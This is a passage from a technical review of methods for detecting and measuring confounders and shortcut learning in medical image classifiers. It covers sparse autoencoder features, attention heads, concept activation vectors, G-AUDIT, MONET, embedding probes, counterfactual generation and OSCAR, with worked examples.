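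This shows that most descriptions fit their images better than descriptions of other features do. It doesn't show that they are precise, since a vague description could still fit better than four that are clearly wrong. The 100 features were the ones whose images were most consistent in the organs they showed, so a typical feature would probably do worse. MedGemma both wrote and judged the descriptions, so its consistent errors could go unnoticed, and no clinician checked the results. The study used only scans without disease, so it couldn't test whether sparse features separate a disease from its confounders.

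### A language model that judges which features are spurious

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a training set from CheXpert with 576 X-rays that showed both a pneumothorax and a chest drain, and 576 that showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of RAD-DINO, a network for radiology images. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when they trained it on data in which drains and pneumothorax were unrelated. These figures are rough because each of the four test groups had only 25 patients.

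The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder that turned RAD-DINO's 768 activations into 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. Some of these features could represent genuine signs of the disease, such as the visible edge of a collapsed lung, and others could represent the drain.

To tell these apart, they showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 five X-rays for each feature, with the regions that activated it highlighted but no drain labels. In one version of the instructions, they told the model that every pneumothorax case had a drain and asked how specifically the feature marked a tube or line. In the other, they didn't mention drains. They asked for a score from 0 (genuine evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue), and listed medical devices and printed text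 among the possible cues.

Only features that scored at least 8 were kept. There were 24 with the first version and 38 with the second, and 18 of these appeared in both. The second version also identified ECG leads, printed text and image borders.

Fel and colleagues checked these judgments against existing drain labels. They used the selected features to rank 600 X-rays by how likely each was to show a drain, and paired high-ranking X-rays with low-ranking ones that had the same diagnosis. They computed eight directions from the differences within pairs, and a "drain" direction from the real labels. About 98% of the length of the drain direction lay within the space spanned by the eight, whichever instructions the language model had received. Eight random directions would capture about 10%. The language model had therefore identified features that track drains, even without being told that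 drains were the problem.

But the audit still used some annotation. The researchers used drain labels to choose the 600 X-rays, so that drains were equally common with and without pneumothorax, and to tune the method, including the number of directions. An auditor who didn't already know about drains couldn't assemble such a balanced set. The check also covers only drains, so it doesn't show whether the language model was right about the other cues, or how often it would misclassify genuine evidence as spurious.

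### An attention head that responds to corner text

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches. Their layers contain attention heads, each of which assigns every patch a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. The weights add up to 1. An auditor can search these heads much as they would search units.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 attention heads of a transformer trained on ordinary photographs. When they gave it a chest X-ray with text in the top left corner, one head put 34.6% of its attention weight on a single patch there. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%, and an even spread would give each patch 0.5%.

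They counted an X-ray as affected if this head's average weight was more than twice as high in the top left corner as in the center. By this measure, 62% of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset and 79% of 200 from an NIH dataset were affected.

To test whether the text was responsible, the researchers filled in the corner with a texture resembling the surrounding tissue. The head's weight on the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the affected X-rays and barely changed in the others (0.99). So something in the corner attracts the head's attention, but it may not be the text itself, since filling in the corner also removes contrast, and the affected X-rays had more contrast there.

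To test whether this head influenced the diagnosis, Muhumuza and Kalenzi took a transformer fine-tuned on CheXpert and set the output of the corresponding head to zero. They then did the same with two more heads they had identified as suspicious.

| Heads removed | Diagnoses changed, affected X-rays | Diagnoses changed, other X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Three | 9.8% | 11.7% |

Removing the heads changed some diagnoses, but no more often in the affected X-rays than in the others. If the classifier had relied on these heads to read the text, diagnoses should have changed more often in the affected X-rays. In a second classifier, removing the first head changed only 0.5% of diagnoses.

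Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the text signal is spread across many parts of the network, so the remaining parts make up for the missing heads. This is possible, since networks often have redundant units, but the results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the classifier hardly used the text. The head already responded to the corner in a network that had never been trained to diagnose anything, so its behavior doesn't show that text is part of the diagnostic rule. The evidence against the two additional heads is also weak, because neither put more than about 9% of its weight on any one patch, which was similar to many ordinary heads.

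Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that their results rule out this simpler explanation, but that would take a different experiment, which is to fill in the text and check whether the diagnoses change. Filling in the text removes the signal from every part of the network at once. If the diagnoses changed, the classifier must have been using something in the corner, and redundancy would explain why removing three heads had no specific effect. If they stayed the same, the classifier probably wasn't using it. The study reports how filling in the corner changed the head's attention, but not how it affected the diagnoses.

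### From a few images to the whole dataset

Suppose an audit has found a dozen images with rulers, either in a cluster or among the images that most activate some unit. To measure how strongly rulers correlate with melanoma, the auditor needs to know which of the thousands of other images have one. Pahde and colleagues address this as part of Reveal2Revise, a framework with four steps: find the confounder, represent it inside the model, correct the model, and evaluate it again. Their 2025 study extends the second step to also produce labels for the dataset.

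The auditor starts by fitting a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction that separates the activations of images with the confounder from those of images without it. Each image x then gets a bias score:

s(x) = h · a(x)

Here h is the CAV and a(x) is the list of the image's activations at the chosen layer. A high score means the image probably contains the confounder. A person looks at the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels, and fits the CAV again. They can repeat this until they find no new examples among the highest-scoring images.

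A layer with two units is enough to show how this works. The auditor starts with two ruler images, with activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two images without rulers, with activations (1, 2) and (1, 0). The simplest CAV is the difference between the two averages, which is (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1). The auditor scores six new images and inspects the top three:

| Image | Activations | First score | What the auditor sees | Score after refitting |
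|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | ruler | 8.5 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 7 | ruler | 6.5 |
| 3 | (1, 4) | 6 | hair, no ruler | 1.25 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 4 | not inspected | 4.5 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | 3 | not inspected | 2 |
| 6 | (0, 2) | 2 | not inspected | −0.5 |

The first CAV gave some weight to the second unit, which also responds to hair. Adding the three inspected images changes the averages to (3.25, 1.75) with a ruler and (1, 2) without, so the new CAV is (2.25, −0.25). The hair image drops from third place to fifth, and image 4 moves up to third. If image 4 has a faint ruler at its edge, the auditor will now find it.

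The time saved depends on how good the ranking is. Wegley and colleagues found a ruler in about 14% of the images in ISIC 2019, so with a perfect ranking, a person would only have to look through that share of the dataset to find every image with a ruler.

Pahde and colleagues tested how well the scores rank images, using artifacts that were already labeled or that they had inserted themselves. They fitted the CAVs with a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, and scored images not used for fitting. CAVs generally ranked the images better than the best single unit did, as expected if features are spread over several units.

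The choice of layer made a large difference. CAVs from later layers could find the X-rays with pacemakers, which are more common in patients with enlarged hearts, but CAVs from early layers could not. The best CAV for rulers came from the third of the four main blocks of a ResNet50.

The rankings also exposed mistakes in the existing labels. Among images not labeled as having a ruler, Pahde and colleagues looked at those that scored around the 99th percentile and found rulers in them. The same happened with pacemakers. A measured error rate can therefore make the ranking look worse than it is, because some of the apparent false alarms are correct.

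However, these tests used existing labels to evaluate the CAVs and choose the best layer. An auditor may have only a dozen images from a cluster, and these may be unrepresentative. If they all show black rulers on the left, the CAV may rank images with white rulers low, and an auditor who checks only the top of the list would miss them. There may also be no layer in which a single direction cleanly separates the two groups. A CAV can also mix the confounder with genuine evidence. Pahde and colleagues give the example of color patterns in a lesion, which a model may not represent separately from natural variation in skin tone.

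### Locating the confounder in each image

The auditor can use the same CAV to locate the confounder in an image. To do this, the auditor runs LRP from the bias score instead of the diagnosis score, giving each unit at the chosen layer a relevance equal to its activation times its entry in the CAV. For image 1 and the refitted CAV, the relevances are 4 × 2.25 = 9 and 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5, which add up to the bias score of 8.5. The heatmap highlights what raised the bias score, whether or not it affected the diagnosis.

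A threshold turns the heatmap into a mask, which could replace some of the manual outlining described earlier. Pahde and colleagues checked the masks on two artifacts they had inserted themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels were affected. Middle layers worked better for locating a timestamp on endoscopy images, and earlier layers for a black microscope circle around a mole. The best layer for locating an artifact wasn't always the best for finding the images that contained it.

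The masks for the microscope circle overlapped poorly with the true area at every layer because the models responded mainly to the edge of the circle, not to the black region outside it. Erasing the artifact with such a mask would leave most of the black region in place. When the artifact is a change in brightness or color across the whole image, the auditor can only use the bias score.

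## How strongly is a suspected confounder tied to the diagnosis in the data?

Once an auditor knows which images contain a ruler, they can measure how strongly rulers are correlated with melanoma by counting. A feature is a risk when it predicts the diagnosis and a network can also detect it in the image. For example, if a clinic sees most of its suspected melanomas on Tuesdays, the weekday predicts the diagnosis, but a network that receives only photographs can't use it unless something in the photographs indicates the day. A network can easily detect a gray background, but this doesn't help it predict the diagnosis if gray backgrounds are equally common with both diagnoses.

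### Measuring the correlation

For two yes-or-no attributes, the phi coefficient is a convenient measure:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of malignant images with and without a ruler, and c and d are the corresponding numbers for benign images. Phi is 0 if rulers and diagnosis are unrelated, and 1 or −1 if one completely determines the other. In the invented ruler dataset, phi is (490 × 490 − 10 × 10) / (500 × 500) = 0.96.

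Phi doesn't suit attributes with many values, such as the hospital or the year. Mutual information does. It measures how much uncertainty about the diagnosis Y disappears when one learns the attribute A:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values and measured in bits. With 500 malignant and 500 benign images, H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Among the images with a ruler, 98% are malignant, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits. The remaining uncertainty is the same among the images without a ruler. The mutual information is therefore about 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits.

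Small values can be misleading. If 63% of malignant images and 37% of benign images had a ruler, someone who guessed the diagnosis from the ruler alone would be right 63% of the time, even though phi would be 0.26 and the mutual information only 0.05 bits.

Attributes with many values also score too high by chance. If every image has its own file number, that number determines the diagnosis within the dataset. The mutual information is then a full bit, even though the number is useless for diagnosing a new patient. Researchers therefore often subtract the amount expected by chance and rescale the result so that 1 means a perfect match.

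### Utility and detectability

G-AUDIT, a method from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applies this idea to every recorded attribute in a dataset. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports its publication in *npj Digital Medicine*. The 2025 preprint by Drenkow and colleagues describes the method and its results in detail.

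The utility of an attribute is its mutual information with the diagnosis label, adjusted for chance. The auditor can compute it from a table of labels and attributes alone. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. To estimate it, the auditor divides the dataset into parts and trains a separate network, called a surrogate, on all but one part to predict the attribute. The surrogate then predicts the attribute for the part left out, and the auditor repeats this until every image has a prediction from a surrogate that never saw it in training. Detectability is the mutual information between these predictions and the true values. For example, if half the images contain rulers and the surrogates are right for 95% of the images with rulers and 95% of those without, detectability is about 0.71 bits.

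A surrogate can also predict the confounder correctly by recognizing the diagnosis rather than the confounder itself. In the ruler dataset, a surrogate that recognized melanoma perfectly could answer "ruler" for every malignant image and be right 98% of the time, even with all the rulers cropped out. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues condition on the label, which means training one surrogate on the malignant images and another on the benign ones. Recognizing the diagnosis doesn't help a surrogate when all its training images share one diagnosis.

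They then pool the predictions from both surrogates into a single figure, which partly undoes the correction. Two surrogates that had learned nothing from the ruler images would give the most common answer in their own group, "ruler" for malignant and "no ruler" for benign. The pooled predictions would still have 0.86 bits of mutual information with the true labels. Computing the mutual information within each diagnosis and averaging the results would avoid this. In practice, surrogates that learn nothing can't score much above the attribute's utility, so the problem is small when utility is low and detectability is high.

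Conditioning on the label makes sense when the disease affects the data, as melanoma affects a photograph of the skin. It can mislead when the label depends on the data instead. Suppose injuries and infections are unrelated among a hospital's patients, and either can be fatal. Among the patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection. A surrogate trained only on the patients who died could use signs of infection to predict who was injured, even though those signs don't help predict injuries among all patients. In such cases, Drenkow and colleagues train a single surrogate on all the data.

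### From utility to a worst-case fall in performance

A utility of 0.05 doesn't tell a developer how much harm to expect. Drenkow and colleagues therefore offer an optional calibration, which uses an artificial marker that the model can't miss, such as a watermark in a fixed position. It works as follows:

1. The auditor puts the marker on every image with one diagnosis and on none with the other, so that its utility is 1.
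2. The auditor lowers the utility by reversing the marker in a random share of the images, adding it where it was absent and removing it where it was present. Reversing it in 2% of images would produce something very like the ruler dataset.
3. At each level of utility, the auditor trains a diagnostic model and tests it twice. In one test set, the marker has the same relationship to the diagnosis as in training. In the other, it always appears with the opposite diagnosis.
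4. The difference in AUC between the two tests is the worst-case fall for that level of utility. The auditor then looks up the fall at the utility of each real attribute.

This estimate is pessimistic, because few real attributes are perfectly detectable and a correlation is more likely to weaken or vanish at a new hospital than to reverse completely. But it isn't a strict upper limit, because the calibration covers one attribute at a time and a model that used several could lose more.

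### Skin images, health records and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, leaving out images with missing attributes. They reduced the diagnoses to malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
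| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size scored highest on both measures. The researchers had resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels before training the surrogates, so the surrogates must have used other traces that correlate with the original size. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic. If so, the top three rows probably reflect a single finding.

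In the calibration, the worst-case fall in AUC at these utilities was about 0.2. That is a large drop given that, judging by the comparison above, using this cue alone would give the correct diagnosis less than two thirds of the time in a balanced dataset. Even a weak correlation can therefore considerably reduce a model's performance if the model relies on it and the correlation then reverses.

The ranking depends on the measure. Macro-averaged F1, another common score for classifiers, balances missed cases against false alarms and weights every category equally. By F1, the surrogates detected sex (0.736) better than image width (0.510). But sex has only two categories, so guessing already does fairly well, whereas width has many, and poor results on a few rare widths can lower the average. Mutual information reverses the order, with 0.168 for sex and 0.865 for width.

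The score of 0.000 for skin color means that skin color hardly predicts malignancy in this dataset, so using it as a shortcut would help a model little. The score doesn't measure whether the model works equally well on all skin colors. A dataset with very few images of dark skin could have the same score and still produce a model that performs poorly on dark skin.

The second audit examined 5,201 short passages from Johns Hopkins health records. The task was to recognize when a doctor's wording stigmatizes a patient. For example, "the patient claims" can express doubt, while "insurance claims" does not. The task had three versions, covering doubts about a patient's credibility, remarks about compliance with treatment, and descriptions of appearance or demeanor. In the compliance and appearance versions, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex.

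Race and sex are still relevant because they are related to specialty. All the obstetrics and gynecology patients in the dataset were female, and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black, so a model that used specialty as a shortcut would treat these groups differently without representing race or sex directly. In the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, but sex was easier to detect than any attribute in the other two tasks.

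The third audit used 34,386 intensive care records, with 40 features each, to predict which patients would die. One of the most detectable attributes was a missing temperature reading, which the table encoded as a negative number. Use of a ventilator or drugs such as dopamine was also highly detectable. Some attributes had enough utility for AUC to fall by 0.2 in the worst case.

Deciding whether these are confounders requires medical judgment. A ventilator is a sign of severe illness, and a doctor might reasonably take it into account. A missing temperature reading mainly reflects what the staff did, which may differ between hospitals. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that high scores can also indicate useful evidence.

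G-AUDIT needs no explanation method or trained diagnostic model, but it can only score attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically detect problems such as the chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays, which researchers originally found by inspecting images, but it could do so only if the dataset had a column for drains. The seven attributes scored in their ISIC audit did not include rulers, although thousands of the images show them.

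### Supplying the missing attributes

An auditor can fill in missing columns with an image–text model, which represents images and phrases in the same space. MONET (medical concept retriever), published in Nature Medicine in 2024, does this for skin images. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford University trained it on 105,550 images with accompanying text from medical articles and textbooks. Training moved each image closer to its own text and away from the texts of other images. To check an image for purple ink, MONET compares the image's closeness to a sentence that mentions purple ink with its closeness to a similar sentence that doesn't. An auditor can repeat this for any phrase without labeling any images.

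To compare two diagnoses, the auditor doesn't even need to score the images separately. It is enough to average the positions of all malignant images, subtract the average for benign images, and check which phrases point in the same direction as the difference:

score(c) = (m₊ − m₋) · t(c)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the two averages and t(c) is the position of the phrase c. In two dimensions, the averages might be (0.5, 0.3) for malignant and (0.2, 0.5) for benign, a difference of (0.3, −0.2). If "ulcer" lies at (0.8, 0.6), its score is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12, so ulcers are associated with malignant images. If "orange sticker" lies at (0, 1), its score is −0.2, so orange stickers are associated with benign ones.

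Board-certified dermatologists verified MONET's annotations, according to *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems*, an article from the developers' computer science department, the Allen School. The study's preprint also compared MONET's scores with existing dermatologist labels for 21 concepts in 1,645 photographs. MONET's average AUC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for both a general image–text model and a network trained directly on such labels.

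That test covered medical features such as ulcers, in ordinary photographs. For artifacts in images taken through a dermatoscope, a skin microscope, MONET's developers showed only the highest-scoring images, which reveals little about how many rulers or ink marks MONET misses. *Derm1M* (2025) introduced a newer model, DermLIP, and compared its ten highest-scoring images for several artifacts with MONET's. DermLIP correctly identified rulers, while MONET had difficulty with subtle ones and did worse on nails.

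Errors like these make correlations look weaker than they are. If a tool were wrong about rulers in a random 20% of the ruler dataset's images, the measured phi would fall from 0.96 to about 0.58, and the mutual information from 0.86 to 0.25 bits. Errors that depend on the diagnosis are worse, because they can create a correlation. If a model tended to mistake bluish melanomas for purple ink, an audit would find a link between ink and melanoma even in a dataset with no ink.

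MONET's developers used it to compare 10,091 malignant with 61,151 benign images from the ISIC archive. They tested 48 medical concepts and eight non-medical ones. Ulcers and erosions were most strongly associated with malignant images, which makes medical sense. Orange stickers were most strongly associated with benign images. Chanwoo Kim, the study's lead author, says in the Allen School article that this is likely because doctors often used the stickers on children, whose moles tend to be benign.

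The developers also compared the two largest sources of images. Redness was associated with malignancy in images from a hospital in Barcelona, but with benign moles in those from the Medical University of Vienna. Pooling the two could hide much of this, because the correlations partly cancel. A model trained on the Vienna images had an AUC of 0.885 on new images from Vienna but 0.707 on those from Barcelona. The model made many errors on several groups of reddish images, including one in which it classified 55 of 74 malignant images as benign. Redness could explain part of the drop in AUC, although the hospitals probably differed in other ways.

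With an image–text model, an auditor can check for attributes that no one recorded, as long as someone can name them. Someone still has to think of an attribute, such as "orange sticker", and add it to the list. The clustering methods described earlier don't have this limitation, so an auditor could use them to find a suspicious group of images and then use MONET to search for the shared feature elsewhere.

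Newer models have much more training data. DermLIP's dataset has about a million image-text pairs. SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026) presents ConceptCLIP, which was trained on 23 million images with text and medical concepts. The images cover skin and many kinds of scan. ConceptCLIP is mainly meant for diagnosis that doctors can interpret, so its accuracy at recognizing rulers and stickers would need separate testing. MONET is still in use, and *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* (2026) describes it alongside DermLIP.

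### Probing a model's embeddings

Detectability concerns what a network could learn from an image, but an auditor can also investigate what an existing network already represents. The auditor takes the network's embedding of each image, a list of several hundred numbers or more from one of its last layers. The auditor then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute from the embeddings. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings contain information about the attribute.

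Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined probes with other tests in a software package. They look for information about an attribute A in the embeddings E that the diagnosis Y doesn't explain:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

The package contains 20 detection methods, and the researchers benchmarked the 13 that need only embeddings and labels. One of these searches for clusters in which one group of patients is overrepresented. Others check whether individual numbers in the embedding differ between groups, or whether a classifier predicts positive more often for one group. All of them need attribute labels, so the package, like G-AUDIT, can't test an attribute that nobody has labeled.

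The embeddings tested came from seven networks run on 2,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, and four networks run on about 1,500 from another collection, MIMIC-CXR. The attributes were sex, age (60 and over or under 60) and race. For sex, 6 to 8 of the 13 tests were positive on CheXpert, and 5 or 6 on MIMIC-CXR. For race, 6 or 7 were positive on CheXpert, and 5 on MIMIC-CXR.

These numbers are weak evidence because some of the tests give false positives. When Cajas and colleagues ran the tests on artificial embeddings that contained no information about the attribute, three of them gave a positive result every time. Without those three, the results for race fall to 3 or 4 of 10 tests on CheXpert and 2 of 10 on MIMIC-CXR. A fourth test, based on frequencies, also gave a false positive every time when the embeddings had 512 numbers, the largest size they tried. Embeddings from RAD-DINO, the radiology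 network, are larger, with 768 numbers. Without that test as well, only the clustering test still detects race in RAD-DINO's embeddings of MIMIC-CXR.

Requiring more tests to agree reduces false alarms but misses weak signals. In the artificial data, requiring at least 7 of 12 tests to agree produced no false alarms. This rule detected moderate and strong differences between groups every time, but never the weakest. None of the results for the full MIMIC-CXR sample would meet this threshold.

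### Why the tests disagree

The probes found sex in most of the networks but never race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks represent sex along a simple direction, since male and female chests differ visibly, but race in a more scattered way. For example, suppose patients in group A have embeddings near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and patients in group B have embeddings near (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them, so a linear probe fails. A clustering method would find four clusters, each containing patients from only one group.

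False alarms explain at least some of the disagreement too, and the results for race don't clearly favor either explanation. The embeddings may well encode race, since earlier studies have shown that networks can predict it from chest X-rays. But a test that also gives a positive result on pure noise provides no evidence of this. On CheXpert X-rays with no abnormal finding, only one test detected sex, and it was one of the three that always give a positive result.

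Turning each result into a yes or no hides further differences. For every network, exactly the same tests were positive for age as for race, although the two attributes have little in common. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to their fixed thresholds, which can produce the same result for signals of different strength. A test could also easily have missed a real difference in the CheXpert group with no abnormal finding, which had only 259 patients.

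Even a reliable positive result shows only that the information is present. A network's embeddings can encode a patient's sex even if the classifier built on them doesn't use it, so Cajas and colleagues treat detection as a reason to investigate further.

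## How much does a trained model rely on the confounder?

Reliance is how much a trained model's predictions depend on the confounder. Neither a strong correlation in the data nor a successful probe measures reliance, because the model may not use the confounder. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for cloudiness in the lungs and one for age, and the diagnosis score is three times the cloudiness plus zero times the age. A probe could recover the age perfectly, but changing that number would not change the diagnosis.

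Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, found that chest X-ray models can encode patients' age about equally well but differ in how much their performance varies with age. The models detected pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Some were trained on data in which patients with and without effusion had similar ages, and others on data in which the two groups' average ages differed by about 11 years. The researchers compared models from which a probe could predict age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age among the models trained on similar ages, and by 47% among those trained on different ages.

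Their method, shortcut testing, changes how much a model encodes an attribute and checks whether its unfairness changes too. During training, the model has a second output that predicts age. Strengthening or reversing the training signal from that output produces models that encode more or less about age. The researchers trained 125 models on each dataset. Models that encoded more about age were clearly less fair in the dataset with the 11-year gap, but there was no significant relationship in the balanced dataset.

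Brown and colleagues also tested a skin model on acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model's performance varied by up to 53% per decade of age, but changing how much it encoded about age had no significant effect. They conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the correlation between the age probe's error and unfairness was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 (p = 0.02) that they treated as a sign of shortcut learning in the original X-ray data.

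### The share of attribution

If an auditor has a mask of the suspected confounder, the simplest measure of reliance is the share of the attribution map that falls inside it:

share = Σ(inside mask) |Rₚ| / Σ(whole image) |Rₚ|

Here Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p. The toy network described earlier assigned a relevance of 4.5 to the ruler, 3.5 to the mole and −1 to the plain skin, so the ruler's share is 4.5 / 9 = 50%. Ignoring negative relevance would make it 56%, and dividing by the output score of 7 would make it 64%. Shares from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way.

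*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios et al., 2023) points out that attribution maps only suit confounders with a definite location and can be unstable. The share of relevance assigned to a feature also doesn't show what the model would do without that feature. Suppose a model computes a score of 5 from a ruler and 4.9 from an irregular border, and outputs the higher score. An attribution method that follows the higher score would assign all the relevance to the ruler, but removing the ruler would lower the output by only 0.1.

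### Sensitivity along a CAV

A confounder without an outline, such as a color cast, may still have a CAV. The auditor can calculate how quickly the diagnosis score rises when the activations move a little in the CAV's direction:

S(x) = h · ∇f(a(x))

As before, h is the CAV and a(x) is the list of activations. ∇f lists how quickly the diagnosis score f rises with each activation. For the ruler CAV (2.25, −0.25) from the earlier example and a gradient of (2, 1), the sensitivity S is 4.5 − 0.25 = 4.25. A well-known version called TCAV (testing with CAVs) measures the share of a class's images for which S is positive.

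TCAV uses only the sign of each image's sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 on every melanoma image would give a score of 100%, the same as a sensitivity of 4.25. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes in the activations, whereas removing a ruler could change them a lot. And if the CAV partly represents something else, such as hair, the measured sensitivity partly reflects the model's response to that.

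### Removing the feature

A more direct test is to change the image and see how the output changes. The auditor can insert the confounder, as in the experiment where a source tag was pasted onto a picture of a Ferrari, or remove it, usually by covering it with a plain patch. If covering the ruler lowers the predicted probability of melanoma from 0.9 to 0.4, the model appears to depend on the ruler.

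The model was probably never trained on images with a blank patch, so the patch itself can change the prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this missingness bias, and found that masking a small part of a photograph could make a convolutional network, a common type of image model, choose the wrong class regardless of which part was hidden.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a model that correctly found a tumor in a brain MRI scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when the researchers masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumor visible. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions toward "healthy", even when the researchers avoided the central regions where tumors were most likely. An auditor who masked a scanner label and saw the same change could wrongly conclude that the model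 had been relying on the label.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal, which adjusts the model's output scores z:

R(z) = Wz + b

MCal fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the model's original prediction for the unmasked one as often as possible. With two diagnoses, this takes only six numbers, and the model stays the same. The correction reduced missingness bias in images, text and tables. When measuring reliance, however, a change in the prediction may be a real effect of losing the confounder, and MCal could cancel part of it. A simple alternative is to mask random regions of the same size and check whether masking the confounder has a larger effect.

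### Generated counterfactual images

Image generators can produce a counterfactual, a version of the same image with one feature changed, without leaving a blank patch. Weng and colleagues used a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. A separate classifier, trained to recognize pacemakers, chest drains or rulers, guided the model to add or remove the object. The method also limited the changes to a small part of the image.

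To test whether this measures reliance, they trained diagnostic models on datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the diagnosis also contained the object. At 50%, the object and the diagnosis were unrelated. The table gives the average change in the model's confidence in the diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the image | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker removed (enlarged heart) | −0.40 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
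| Pacemaker added | +0.26 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain removed (pneumothorax) | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Chest drain added | +0.22 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Ruler removed (malignant mole) | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Ruler added | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

The effects were largest for the models trained on the most biased data, as expected. But at 100%, removing a drain hardly changed the prediction, while adding one changed it considerably, so testing only removal would have suggested that this model barely used drains.

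The generated changes shifted the pacemaker classifier's confidence by an average of 0.76, but the drain classifier's by only 0.22. Incomplete editing may explain part of this difference. If the generator often left part of a drain in place, the test would underestimate reliance on drains. These shifts therefore can't be used to rank how much models rely on different objects.

A generator can also make unwanted changes. If it was trained on data in which pacemakers often occur with enlarged hearts, it might shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease, but they acknowledge that some images still changed more than intended. Even for the model trained on balanced data, editing the pacemaker shifted individual predictions up or down by an average of 0.12. These shifts nearly canceled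 out in the table, so an auditor who ignored their direction would conclude that the model relies on the pacemaker when it may not.

Some confounders affect the whole image. Staff often X-ray patients from front to back if they are too ill to stand, and from back to front otherwise, so a model can use the view as a shortcut for detecting illness. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator that can change the view. They trained ten models to detect effusion, planting increasingly strong correlations between view and diagnosis. Changing the view altered 11% of predictions when there was no planted correlation and 47% when the correlation was strongest. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it would not have revealed how much the models relied on the view.

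The 11% suggests that the edit has side effects, though the model could also have used the view for other reasons. In tests of the generator, a separate classifier recognized the new view in 99.6% of images, but its effusion prediction matched the patient's original status in only 72.6%. When the generator changed the patient's age instead, the prediction matched in 82.7%. Some of the mismatch must come from the classifier's errors, but changing the view probably also altered some signs of effusion. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the image and the attributes the generator controls. Xing and colleagues accept that real data probably violate this assumption.

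### Comparing three models with OSCAR

Sex is another attribute that an auditor can't easily cover or outline in an X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations) for such cases. OSCAR tests whether a diagnostic model focuses on the same parts of the image as a model trained to predict the attribute.

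1. The auditor takes the task model and trains two more. The attribute model predicts sex from the images. The reference model predicts the diagnosis, but its training data are balanced so that sex and diagnosis are approximately unrelated.
2. Each model produces an attribution map for every test image. The auditor divides the maps into the same regions, using a grid, image edges or an anatomical atlas, and ranks the regions by their average attribution.
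3. For each model, the auditor takes the median rank of every region across all images. This gives three lists, one per model.
4. The auditor calculates how closely the lists for the task model and the attribute model agree, after accounting for the reference model.

The last step is needed because two models may both focus on the lungs simply because the lungs fill most of the image. Partial correlation removes the agreement that the reference model can explain:

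ρ(T,A·B) = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

T is the task model, A the attribute model and B the reference model, and each r is the ordinary correlation between two lists. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 between T and A, 0.5 between T and B, and 0.4 between A and B. The numerator is 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the denominator is √(0.75 × 0.84) ≈ 0.79. The partial correlation is about 0.63, so most of the agreement between T and A remains. If the correlation with B were instead 0.9 for T and 0.7 for A, and the correlation between T and A were still 0.7, the partial correlation would be about 0.22.

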